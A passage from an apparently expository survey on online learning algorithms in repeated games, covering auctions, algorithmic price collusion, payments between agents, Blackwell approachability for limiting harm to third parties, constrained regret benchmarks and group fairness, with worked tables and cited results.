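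Pareto-optimality also concerns only the long run. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2026) simulated auctions of 1,000 rounds between two users who each value the item at 1. The no-swap-regret agents used Blum and Mansour's slower-learning construction. The auctioneer's revenue below is the item's value minus the users' payoffs.

| Agents | Second-price: users earn | Second-price: auctioneer earns | First-price: users earn | First-price: auctioneer earns |
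|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exponential weights | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Exponential weights, no-swap-regret | 0.41, 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Both no-swap-regret | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.72 |

In the second-price auction, each user does better with exponential weights, whichever algorithm the other user chooses, and the auctioneer does best when both choose it. In the first-price auction, each user does better with a no-swap-regret agent, and the auctioneer does worst when both choose one. Learning speed seems to matter more here than the type of regret. When Xu and colleagues raised the no-swap-regret agent's learning rate and lowered the exponential-weights agent's, the no-swap-regret agent earned 0.16 in the second-price auction between the two, and the exponential-weights agent earned only 0.03.

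### Sellers who tune their software

Users can also choose an algorithm's settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies two sellers who both use Q-learning, which does not guarantee low regret. Each seller sets how fast its program learns, how often it tries a random price, and how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs then set prices from 0 to 6 for 40,000 rounds. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, and demand is 6 minus the lower price.

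Each seller had ten values to choose from for each of three settings, or 1,000 options. The researchers simulated each of the million pairs of options 40 times and found a single equilibrium, in which both sellers choose a learning rate of 0.12, a 28% chance of setting a random price, and a weight of 0.22 on the next round's value. Prices keep fluctuating, and average profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

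In the most profitable pairs of settings for the sellers, one pricing program learns fast, experiments often and gives a lot of weight to the future. The other learns slowly, experiments rarely and gives the future little weight, and it earns more. At least one seller could gain by changing its settings, so sellers who choose independently would not settle on these pairs. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high prices between such programs are a sign that somebody coordinated the settings. They note that a platform supplying pricing software to competing sellers could coordinate them.

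That conclusion depends on limiting sellers to Q-learning and counting the profits they lose while learning. A seller that could choose any program might draw its prices from a fixed distribution, as in the earlier equilibrium with a no-swap-regret learner. Customers could then pay well above the competitive price even if the sellers didn't coordinate.

Sellers who do coordinate can still comply with a regret rule. Maiti and colleagues prove that even if the rule requires algorithms to have no swap regret, two sellers can pick algorithms that satisfy it and together lead to any correlated equilibrium the sellers want.

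### Payments between users

Users may also let their agents pay one another. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user sets a policy for what their agent will pay the others after each outcome. The agents then learn as usual, counting payments as part of their payoffs.

In a second-price auction, Finn's agent could pay Erin's a tiny amount whenever her agent bids zero and his bids 0.5. To prevent Erin from bribing his agent to change its bid, Finn also commits his agent to paying her a very large sum if it bids anything other than 0.5. His agent learns to bid 0.5 every time, so he pays almost nothing in penalties. Erin's agent learns to bid zero, since winning would cost more than the item is worth to her. Finn earns almost 0.5 per auction, Erin earns a little, and the auctioneer's average revenue goes to zero. This works with any no-regret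 agents, including those with no swap regret.

Payments between users also undermine the first-price auction, where misreporting did not help. Suppose the item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, and both agents are mean-based. The first user does best by offering the second user 0.25 whenever that user's agent bids zero.

| | First user earns | Second user earns | Auctioneer earns | Total |
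|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Payment of 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The total falls because the second user now wins 18% of the auctions. The table assumes that only the first user makes payments. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if both users can make payments, every equilibrium still leaves both users better off, and the auctioneer worse off, than without payments.

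With only two users, payments never leave either worse off in equilibrium, because a user who disliked the result could return whatever it received and stop paying. With three or more, a payment between two users can harm another user who cannot cancel it. People outside the game, such as the auctioneer, lack this protection even with two users.

Customers can lose in the same way. In the pricing game where two sellers can charge 2 or 4, one seller could replace the trade association and promise its rival 2 for every round in which only the rival charges 4. Both agents would then learn to charge 4. The first seller's profit would rise from 7 to 12 a round, so it has reason to make the promise without any outside money.

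Payments can also help an outsider who benefits when the users cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each user's agent normally learns to defect, and both users earn 1/3. If the first user offers the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the first earns nearly 5/3 and the second slightly more than before.

Antitrust law limits payments between competing firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots in blockchain markets already pay to have transactions processed first, with little regulation.

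### When users' incentives support a rule

A regret requirement hardly restricts users who can state any goal they like. A seller who wants to charge 4 in every round can tell its program that a price of 4 is worth 1 and every other price is worth nothing. The program will learn to charge 4 and have no regret of either kind for that goal. A requirement on the software therefore needs a separate check that the stated goal matches the user's real payoff.

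An audit of sales records can provide that check by using the seller's true costs, but it may catch harmless lies better than harmful ones. The two sellers who pretend to have costs raise the price by 9%, yet each has regret of only about 0.002 per round, less than half a percent of its profit. The two sellers who understate their costs lower the price, and their regret is an eighth of their profit. A regulator who could not rule out the inflated cost would find no regret at all for the sellers who pretend to have costs.

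Users have good reason to comply honestly when the rule protects them from an optimizer, or when reporting the truth is their best strategy, as in a single-item first-price auction without payments. In that auction, requiring bidding agents to have no swap regret would also guarantee the auctioneer revenue of about the second-highest value. Users have reason to get around the rule when a false goal or a payment would make their rivals compete less. They may also prefer a forbidden algorithm, as some workers would in the contracts discussed earlier where a learner earns more by being manipulable.

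## Putting the third party's payoff into the learning rule

The no-regret, no-swap-regret and calibration conditions all leave out the third party's payoff. A designer can write that payoff into the learning rule and limit the harm directly. An exact test shows whether a given limit is achievable, but meeting the limit usually lowers the learner's own payoff.

### The most a learner can secure

Suppose the learner cared only about the third party. In the worst case, the optimizer wants to hurt the third party as much as possible, so the two play a zero-sum game with the value

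$$v_C=\max_{x}\min_{y}u_C(x,y)=\min_{y}\max_{x}u_C(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are mixed actions. The learner can guarantee the third party an average of $v_C$ by repeating the $x$ that achieves the maximum on the left. It can't guarantee more, because the optimizer can repeat the $y$ that achieves the minimum on the right. A standard that requires the third party to average at least $v$ is therefore achievable if and only if $v\le v_C$, and one linear program calculates $v_C$.

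In the Up/Down game, a learner that always plays Left causes the third party no loss, so it can meet any limit on the third party's average loss. The shop that can charge 1, 2 or 3 dollars can also guarantee that customers pay at most 2 dollars on average by always charging 2.

The learner has less influence in the pricing game from Crippa and colleagues. Customers there spend 14 if both sellers charge 2, 16 if only one does, and 24 if both charge 4. A seller that always charges 2 keeps customers' spending at or below 16. No learning rule for one seller can guarantee less, because the rival may always charge 4, so 16 is the lowest limit that passes the test.

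### Putting a weight on harm

A learner that also counts its own payoff could run an ordinary no-regret algorithm on the sum $u_L+w\,u_C$, where $w$ is the weight on the third party's payoff. If the optimizer in the Up/Down game always plays Down, this sum is $1-10w$ for Right and 0 for Left. The learner therefore settles on Right if $w$ is below 0.1, so the third party loses 10 a round, and on Left if $w$ is above 0.1, so the third party loses nothing.

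No fixed weight reliably produces an average loss of 1. To reach a limit on harm without exceeding it, a learner has to adjust the weight as it learns.

### Blackwell's theorem

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied games in which each round produces a vector of payoffs, $m(x,y)$. The learner wants the average vector to approach a closed, convex target set $S$. For example, $S$ could contain every outcome in which the learner averages at least 0.1 and the third party loses at most 1. The set is approachable if the learner has a rule that makes the distance from the average to $S$ go to zero, whatever the opponent does.

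By Blackwell's theorem, $S$ is approachable if and only if, for every mixed action $y$ of the opponent, the learner has some mixed action $x$ with $m(x,y)$ in $S$.

The condition is necessary because an opponent could repeat any $y$ for which the learner had no such response. Its sufficiency is more surprising, because the condition lets the learner choose $x$ after seeing $y$, while in the game the learner has to choose without knowing $y$. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains that a learner with a single payoff can reach an achievable target in one round, but a learner with two or more payoffs may only reach it on average over time.

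For regret, for example, the vector has one entry for each action $k$, equal to $u_L(x,y)-u_L(k,y)$, and the target is the set of vectors without negative entries. The learner meets Blackwell's condition by best-responding to $y$, so no-regret algorithms must exist. But in the Up/Down game, no single mix of Left and Right is a best response to both Up and Down, so the learner can't reach the target in one round.

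Equivalently, a convex set is approachable if and only if every halfspace containing it is approachable, as *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) explains. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Halfspaces are easier to check because each one corresponds to a choice of weights on the learner's and the third party's payoffs, and staying inside it means keeping the weighted sum above some level. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) points out that this is the same as guaranteeing a payoff in an ordinary game.

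### Steering towards the target

Blackwell's algorithm chooses new weights in every round. While the average payoff is outside the target, the learner does the following:

1. Find the point of $S$ closest to the average payoff so far.
2. Draw a boundary through that point, at right angles to the line that joins it to the average. All of $S$ lies on the far side of this boundary.
3. Play a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff on the same side as $S$, whatever the opponent does.

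The table applies this to the Up/Down game, where the target is for the learner to average at least 0.1 and the third party to lose at most 1.

| Learner's average payoff | Third party's average loss | Closest target point | What the learner must guarantee this round | Share of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 | Payoff of at least 0.1 | 10% to 90% |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.30, 1.00 | Loss of at most 1 | At most 10% |
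| 0.04 | 1.08 | 0.10, 1.00 | 3 × payoff − 4 × loss of at least −3.7 | At most 10% |

Playing Right exactly 10% of the time would meet this target in every round. Steering gives the learner more freedom, since it can play Right more often when the third party has lost little so far.

Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, give a proof that also covers games where the learner sees some information before each round. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average payoff to $S$ after $t$ rounds, and let $K$ be the largest possible squared distance between one round's payoff and the closest target point. Because of the third step, the new payoff does not push the average further from $S$ in expectation, apart from a term of at most $K$:

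$$(t+1)^2\,\mathbb E[d_{t+1}^2]\;\le\;t^2\,\mathbb E[d_t^2]+K.$$

Summing this over $T$ rounds gives $\mathbb E[d_T^2]\le K/T$, so the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as regret. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (Shimkin, 2015) shows that many other online learning algorithms can choose the steering direction, and that Blackwell's original method is a special case.

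### Adding a harm limit to a regret requirement

A regulator might want the learner to have no regret and also to keep the third party's harm within a limit. By Blackwell's condition, the learner can do both only if every $y$ has a best response that keeps the harm within that limit. The Up/Down game fails this condition for every limit below 10, because the only best response to constant Down is Right, which harms the third party by 10 a round.

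If the limit is 1, a learner facing constant Down can play Right a tenth of the time. It then earns 0.1 a round. Always playing Right would have earned 1 a round, so its regret is 0.9 a round.

| Limit on average loss | Share of Right against constant Down | Learner earns | Learner's regret | Most the learner can secure against any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
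| 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A limit of 5 does not reduce what the learner can secure in the worst case, because tossing a fair coin each round always earns it 0.5, and the third party then loses at most 5 on average.

The conflict between harm limits and regret is general. The discussion of menus showed that, ties aside, if a no-swap-regret algorithm does not meet a harm limit, no other no-regret algorithm can guarantee it. Requiring the learner to meet the limit as well as have no regret helps only when a tie lets it favour the third party without reducing its own payoff, as with the two suppliers who charge the same price.

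Limiting the learner may also work less well than intervening on the optimizer. In the Up/Down game, under the fine on the optimizer discussed earlier, the learner earns about 0.5 a round and the third party loses nothing. Under a limit of 1 on the learner, with the optimizer always playing Down, the learner earns 0.1 and the third party still loses 1.

### Regret relative to what the limit allowed

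It may be unfair to compare the learner with an action that would have broken the limit. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) define the benchmark $r^*(q)$ as the most the learner could have earned with one mixed action that met the limit against $q$, the overall frequencies of the opponent's actions. Against constant Down with a limit of 1, the benchmark is 0.1, so the learner in the table has no regret by this standard.

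Mannor and colleagues prove that even this benchmark is unattainable in some games. In their example, we can picture the learner choosing whether to run a factory at full or reduced output, while the opponent chooses whether conditions are safe or risky. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then a penalty, and the average penalty must not exceed zero.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
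| **Reduced** | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

If at most half of the rounds are risky, the learner could have chosen Full throughout, so the benchmark is 1. If every round is risky, it could have chosen Full only half the time, and the benchmark is 0.

The opponent keeps conditions risky until the learner's overall share of Full falls to three quarters, then makes them safe for as many rounds as they were risky, and starts again. If the share never falls that far, conditions stay risky forever and the learner breaks the limit. If the share does fall that far each time, half of all rounds have been safe at the end of each cycle, so the benchmark is 1. By then the learner has chosen Full in at most 7/8 of all rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round. This shortfall of at least 1/8 recurs at the end of every cycle, however long the run is.

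The learner has to hold back during a risky period in case the period never ends, but if safe rounds follow, holding back turns out to have been unnecessary.

The learner can attain a lower benchmark, the convex hull of $r^*$, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds $r^*$. In the factory example, the hull is $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of risky rounds. When half the rounds are risky, the learner can be sure of 0.5, while $r^*$ is 1. Mannor and colleagues prove that the hull is attainable whenever the learner can meet the limit against every mixed action of the opponent. With a single limit, no continuous benchmark above the hull is attainable.

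The shortfall can be much smaller. In the Up/Down game with a limit of 1, the hull is never more than 0.02 below the benchmark.

A learner can attain the hull by using calibrated forecasts. In each round, it forecasts the opponent's mixed action and plays the best response to that forecast that also meets the limit. Over all the rounds with the same forecast, the opponent's actual play matches the forecast on average, so the limit holds across those rounds and therefore overall. The learner earns the average of $r^*$ over its forecasts, which is at least the hull's value at the opponent's overall frequencies.

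In 2009, Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to make such forecasts, so they also tried simpler methods without the same guarantee. One runs exponential weights on the learner's payoff minus a multiple of the penalty. It doubles the multiple whenever the average penalty is over the limit and halves it otherwise. They tested their methods on software that decides when to put a computer's processor to sleep. Sleeping saves power, but the user may notice a delay when the processor wakes up, so the limit applies to how often this happens.

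The problem disappears if the penalty depends only on the learner's own actions, because the benchmark is then already convex and the learner can attain it. For example, a factory whose emissions depend only on its own production method can meet an emissions limit and still earn as much as the best permitted mix of methods.

### Easier benchmarks and guaranteed shares

A learner that can't match the benchmark may still be able to guarantee a fixed share of it, called a competitive ratio. Suppose the learner's payoffs are never negative and it has a safe mixed action that keeps the expected penalty at least $s$ below the limit, whatever the opponent does. Suppose also that the penalty never exceeds the limit by more than $e$ in any round. The learner can then guarantee at least

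$$\frac{s}{s+e}$$

of the benchmark.

To see why, let $p$ be the best mixed action in hindsight. A learner that played $p$ with probability $s/(s+e)$ and the safe action otherwise would meet the limit against every possible opponent, because the most $p$ could add to the expected penalty equals the least the safe action would subtract. It would also earn at least $s/(s+e)$ times as much as $p$. The hull averages the benchmark over different mixes of the opponent's actions, and the learner can play this same combination against all of them, so the hull is at least $s/(s+e)$ times $p$'s payoff.

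The ratio can be a very loose lower bound. In the Up/Down game with a limit of 1, Left leaves a margin of 1 and the worst outcome exceeds the limit by 9, so the formula guarantees only a tenth of the benchmark. The hull is actually never less than 94% of the benchmark.

Other researchers have instead changed what the learner is compared with. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner with policies that keep to the budget over every window of $K$ rounds, not just over the whole run. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) describes a line of research that considers only actions that meet the constraint in every round.

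These comparisons are easier for the learner because they rule out more alternatives. In the factory example, a mixed action that keeps the expected penalty at or below zero in every round can use Full at most half the time. If half the rounds are risky, that mixed action earns 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 the learner can secure anyway. So a learner may have no regret by such a standard and still earn much less than it could have.

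A limit on the average also does not control when the harm occurs. In a 1,000-round Up/Down game with a limit of 1, the third party could lose nothing for 900 rounds and then 10 in each of the last 100. A limit that applies to every window of 50 rounds would prevent this but would further reduce the learner's payoff.

### Fairness to groups

Fairness research is a good test of such rules because it is about whether a learner can perform well while treating groups of people equally. The people affected are often third parties, such as patients whose treatment depends on a program's predictions.

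*On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner that combines several predictors may treat groups unequally even if each predictor on its own treats them equally. The proof uses an example that can be pictured as a clinic with two equally large groups of patients, A and B.

The clinic's program chooses between two predictors. One always says that the patient does not need treatment. The other is wrong slightly more than 25% of the time, for every kind of patient. In each half of the run, half of group A needs treatment. In group B, nobody needs it in the first half of the run and everyone does in the second. Over the whole run, exactly half of each group needs treatment.

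In the first half, the predictor that always says no is wrong for a quarter of patients, which makes it very slightly better than the other. A no-regret program therefore has to use it almost all the time. In the second half, the same predictor is wrong for three quarters of patients, and the program has to switch quickly to avoid regret.

| Patients in need whom the program misses | First half | Second half | Whole run |
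|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Group B | Nobody needs treatment | 25% | 25% |

The gap is 37.5 percentage points. Any no-regret program that ignores group membership can produce a gap this large, up to a small error. The order in which patients arrive causes the gap, since either predictor, if used throughout, would have missed the same share of both groups.

Letting the program use group membership does not solve the problem. Blum and colleagues describe an opponent who decides whether each patient needs treatment after seeing how likely the program is to refuse it. At first, patients in the smaller group need treatment only when the program has about a 99% chance of refusing it. If that group makes up a quarter of patients, the program misses about 99% of its members who need treatment, and at most 67% of those in the larger group.

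If each predictor has the same error rate for both groups, the program can achieve equal overall error rates by running a separate copy of exponential weights for each group. Each copy does about as well as the best predictor for its group, and no better, so the groups end up with equal error rates.

A better learner can break this equality. Suppose everyone in group A needs treatment in the first half of a run and nobody does in the second, while each patient in group B needs treatment with probability one half throughout. The two predictors are "always yes" and "always no", and each is wrong half the time for both groups. Exponential weights keeps predicting yes for group A long after the change, so it is wrong about half the time for both groups. An algorithm that adapts quickly makes almost no mistakes on group A but is still wrong half the time on group B. Exponential weights keeps the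 error rates equal here because it responds slowly, which is also why an optimizer can manipulate a mean-based learner. Blum and colleagues prove that algorithms designed to adapt to change can't guarantee equal error rates.

Chzhen and colleagues use Blackwell's condition to find out which goals can be achieved together. Their learner sees some features of each person before deciding, but sees the person's group only afterwards.

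| Learning goal | Fairness condition | Achievable together? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | Same average forecast for both groups | Yes |
| No regret within each group | None beyond the goal itself | In special cases |
| No regret overall | Same average payoff from both groups | Not in general |
| Calibration within each group | Same average forecast for both groups | Only with a trade-off |

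The top row is possible because the learner could give everyone the same forecast, equal to the overall average. Forecasts like this are fair by this definition but not very useful.

A learner can fail to achieve no regret within each group when the groups need different decisions and it can't tell them apart. It can succeed if the features reveal the group, or if the group has no effect on payoffs or on the opponent's choices. Equal average payoffs conflict with no regret when one group is easier to predict. If a learner can be right about everyone in one group but only 55% of the other, avoiding regret produces a 45-point gap in accuracy. The learner could close that gap only by making deliberate mistakes about the easier group.

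For the last row, Chzhen and colleagues calculate the exact trade-off, up to a small rounding error. It depends on a distance $D$ between the groups, which is 0 if they have the same mix of features and 1 if no feature is common to both. If the group affects outcomes only through those features, then in the worst case

$$\text{calibration error}+\text{gap between average forecasts}=D.$$

With $D=0.4$, the learner can have calibrated forecasts with a gap of 0.4 in average forecasts, equal average forecasts with a calibration error of 0.4, or anything in between. If outcomes may also depend directly on the group, the gap and the calibration error sum to 1, so the calibration error is at least 0.6 even with the largest possible gap.

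### Several learners without a shared coin

A third party may depend on several learners at once. Suppose two guards protect a site with two gates, and an intruder picks one gate. The site is safe only if both guards are at that gate. If the guards could share a secret coin toss, they could always go to the same gate, and the site would be safe half the time. If they have to randomise separately, the best they can do is each toss their own coin, which makes the site safe only a quarter of the time.

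This example comes from Collina and colleagues, who extended Blackwell's theorem to several learners without shared randomness. The response condition and the halfspace condition are equivalent for one learner, but only the halfspace condition correctly determines approachability for several. A closed and bounded convex target is approachable if and only if, for every halfspace containing it, the learners have independent mixed actions that keep the expected payoff in that halfspace, whatever the optimizer does.

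The guard example shows why the response condition is not sufficient. If the guards knew how likely the intruder was to pick each gate, they could both go to the likelier one and keep the site safe at least half the time. But the intruder can work out each guard's probabilities and choose the gate where the two guards are less likely to meet, so the site is safe at most a quarter of the time on average.

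The response condition isn't necessary either. Suppose the guards' only task is to always be at the same gate and to spend half their time at each. No pair of independent coin tosses achieves this in a single round, but the guards can do it over time by alternating between the gates together.

The learners approach a target by keeping a running sum of errors, as in the remedy for joint manipulation, but here they measure the errors in payoffs. The average distance to the target again shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The learners don't need to communicate, but they must all know the payoff vector, see the optimizer's actions and break ties in the same way.

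### Knowledge and influence

All these rules need information about the third party that a regret rule does not. In the basic version of approachability, the learner has to know the payoff vector. Chzhen and colleagues relax this requirement slightly. Their learner need not know in advance how common each group is, or the exact target set, if it can estimate them well enough. It updates its estimate of the target after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. It still has to observe each person's group and the resulting payoff.

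*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a learner that must, with high probability, satisfy a safety constraint in every round without knowing it in advance. The algorithm estimates the constraint from data and adjusts an ordinary learner's choices to satisfy it. With linear constraints, regret relative to the best safe action grows only like $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In general, regret depends on how hard it is to learn safely, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable.

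Some harms never appear in the data, as with the hospital that withheld radiotherapy or a factory with no sensors downstream. The learner could ask the people affected, but they may exaggerate to get a stricter limit.

Even perfect information doesn't help if the learner has too little influence. If the third party's payoff depends only on the optimizer, $v_C$ is the worst payoff the optimizer can give the third party, and the learner's rule makes no difference. More learners may have more influence. In the pricing game, one seller can guarantee that customers spend no more than 16, and two sellers who both follow such a rule can lower that limit to 14.

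When two sellers offer identical goods, either one can protect customers alone. If one seller never charges more than 0.20, customers pay at most 0.20 whatever its rival does, whereas a single no-regret seller guarantees them no protection. A regulator can check this limit from what customers paid, without estimating sales at prices nobody charged. But if the rival always charges the monopoly price of 1, the seller earns 0.20 a round when it could have earned almost 1, so it has a strong incentive to abandon the rule.
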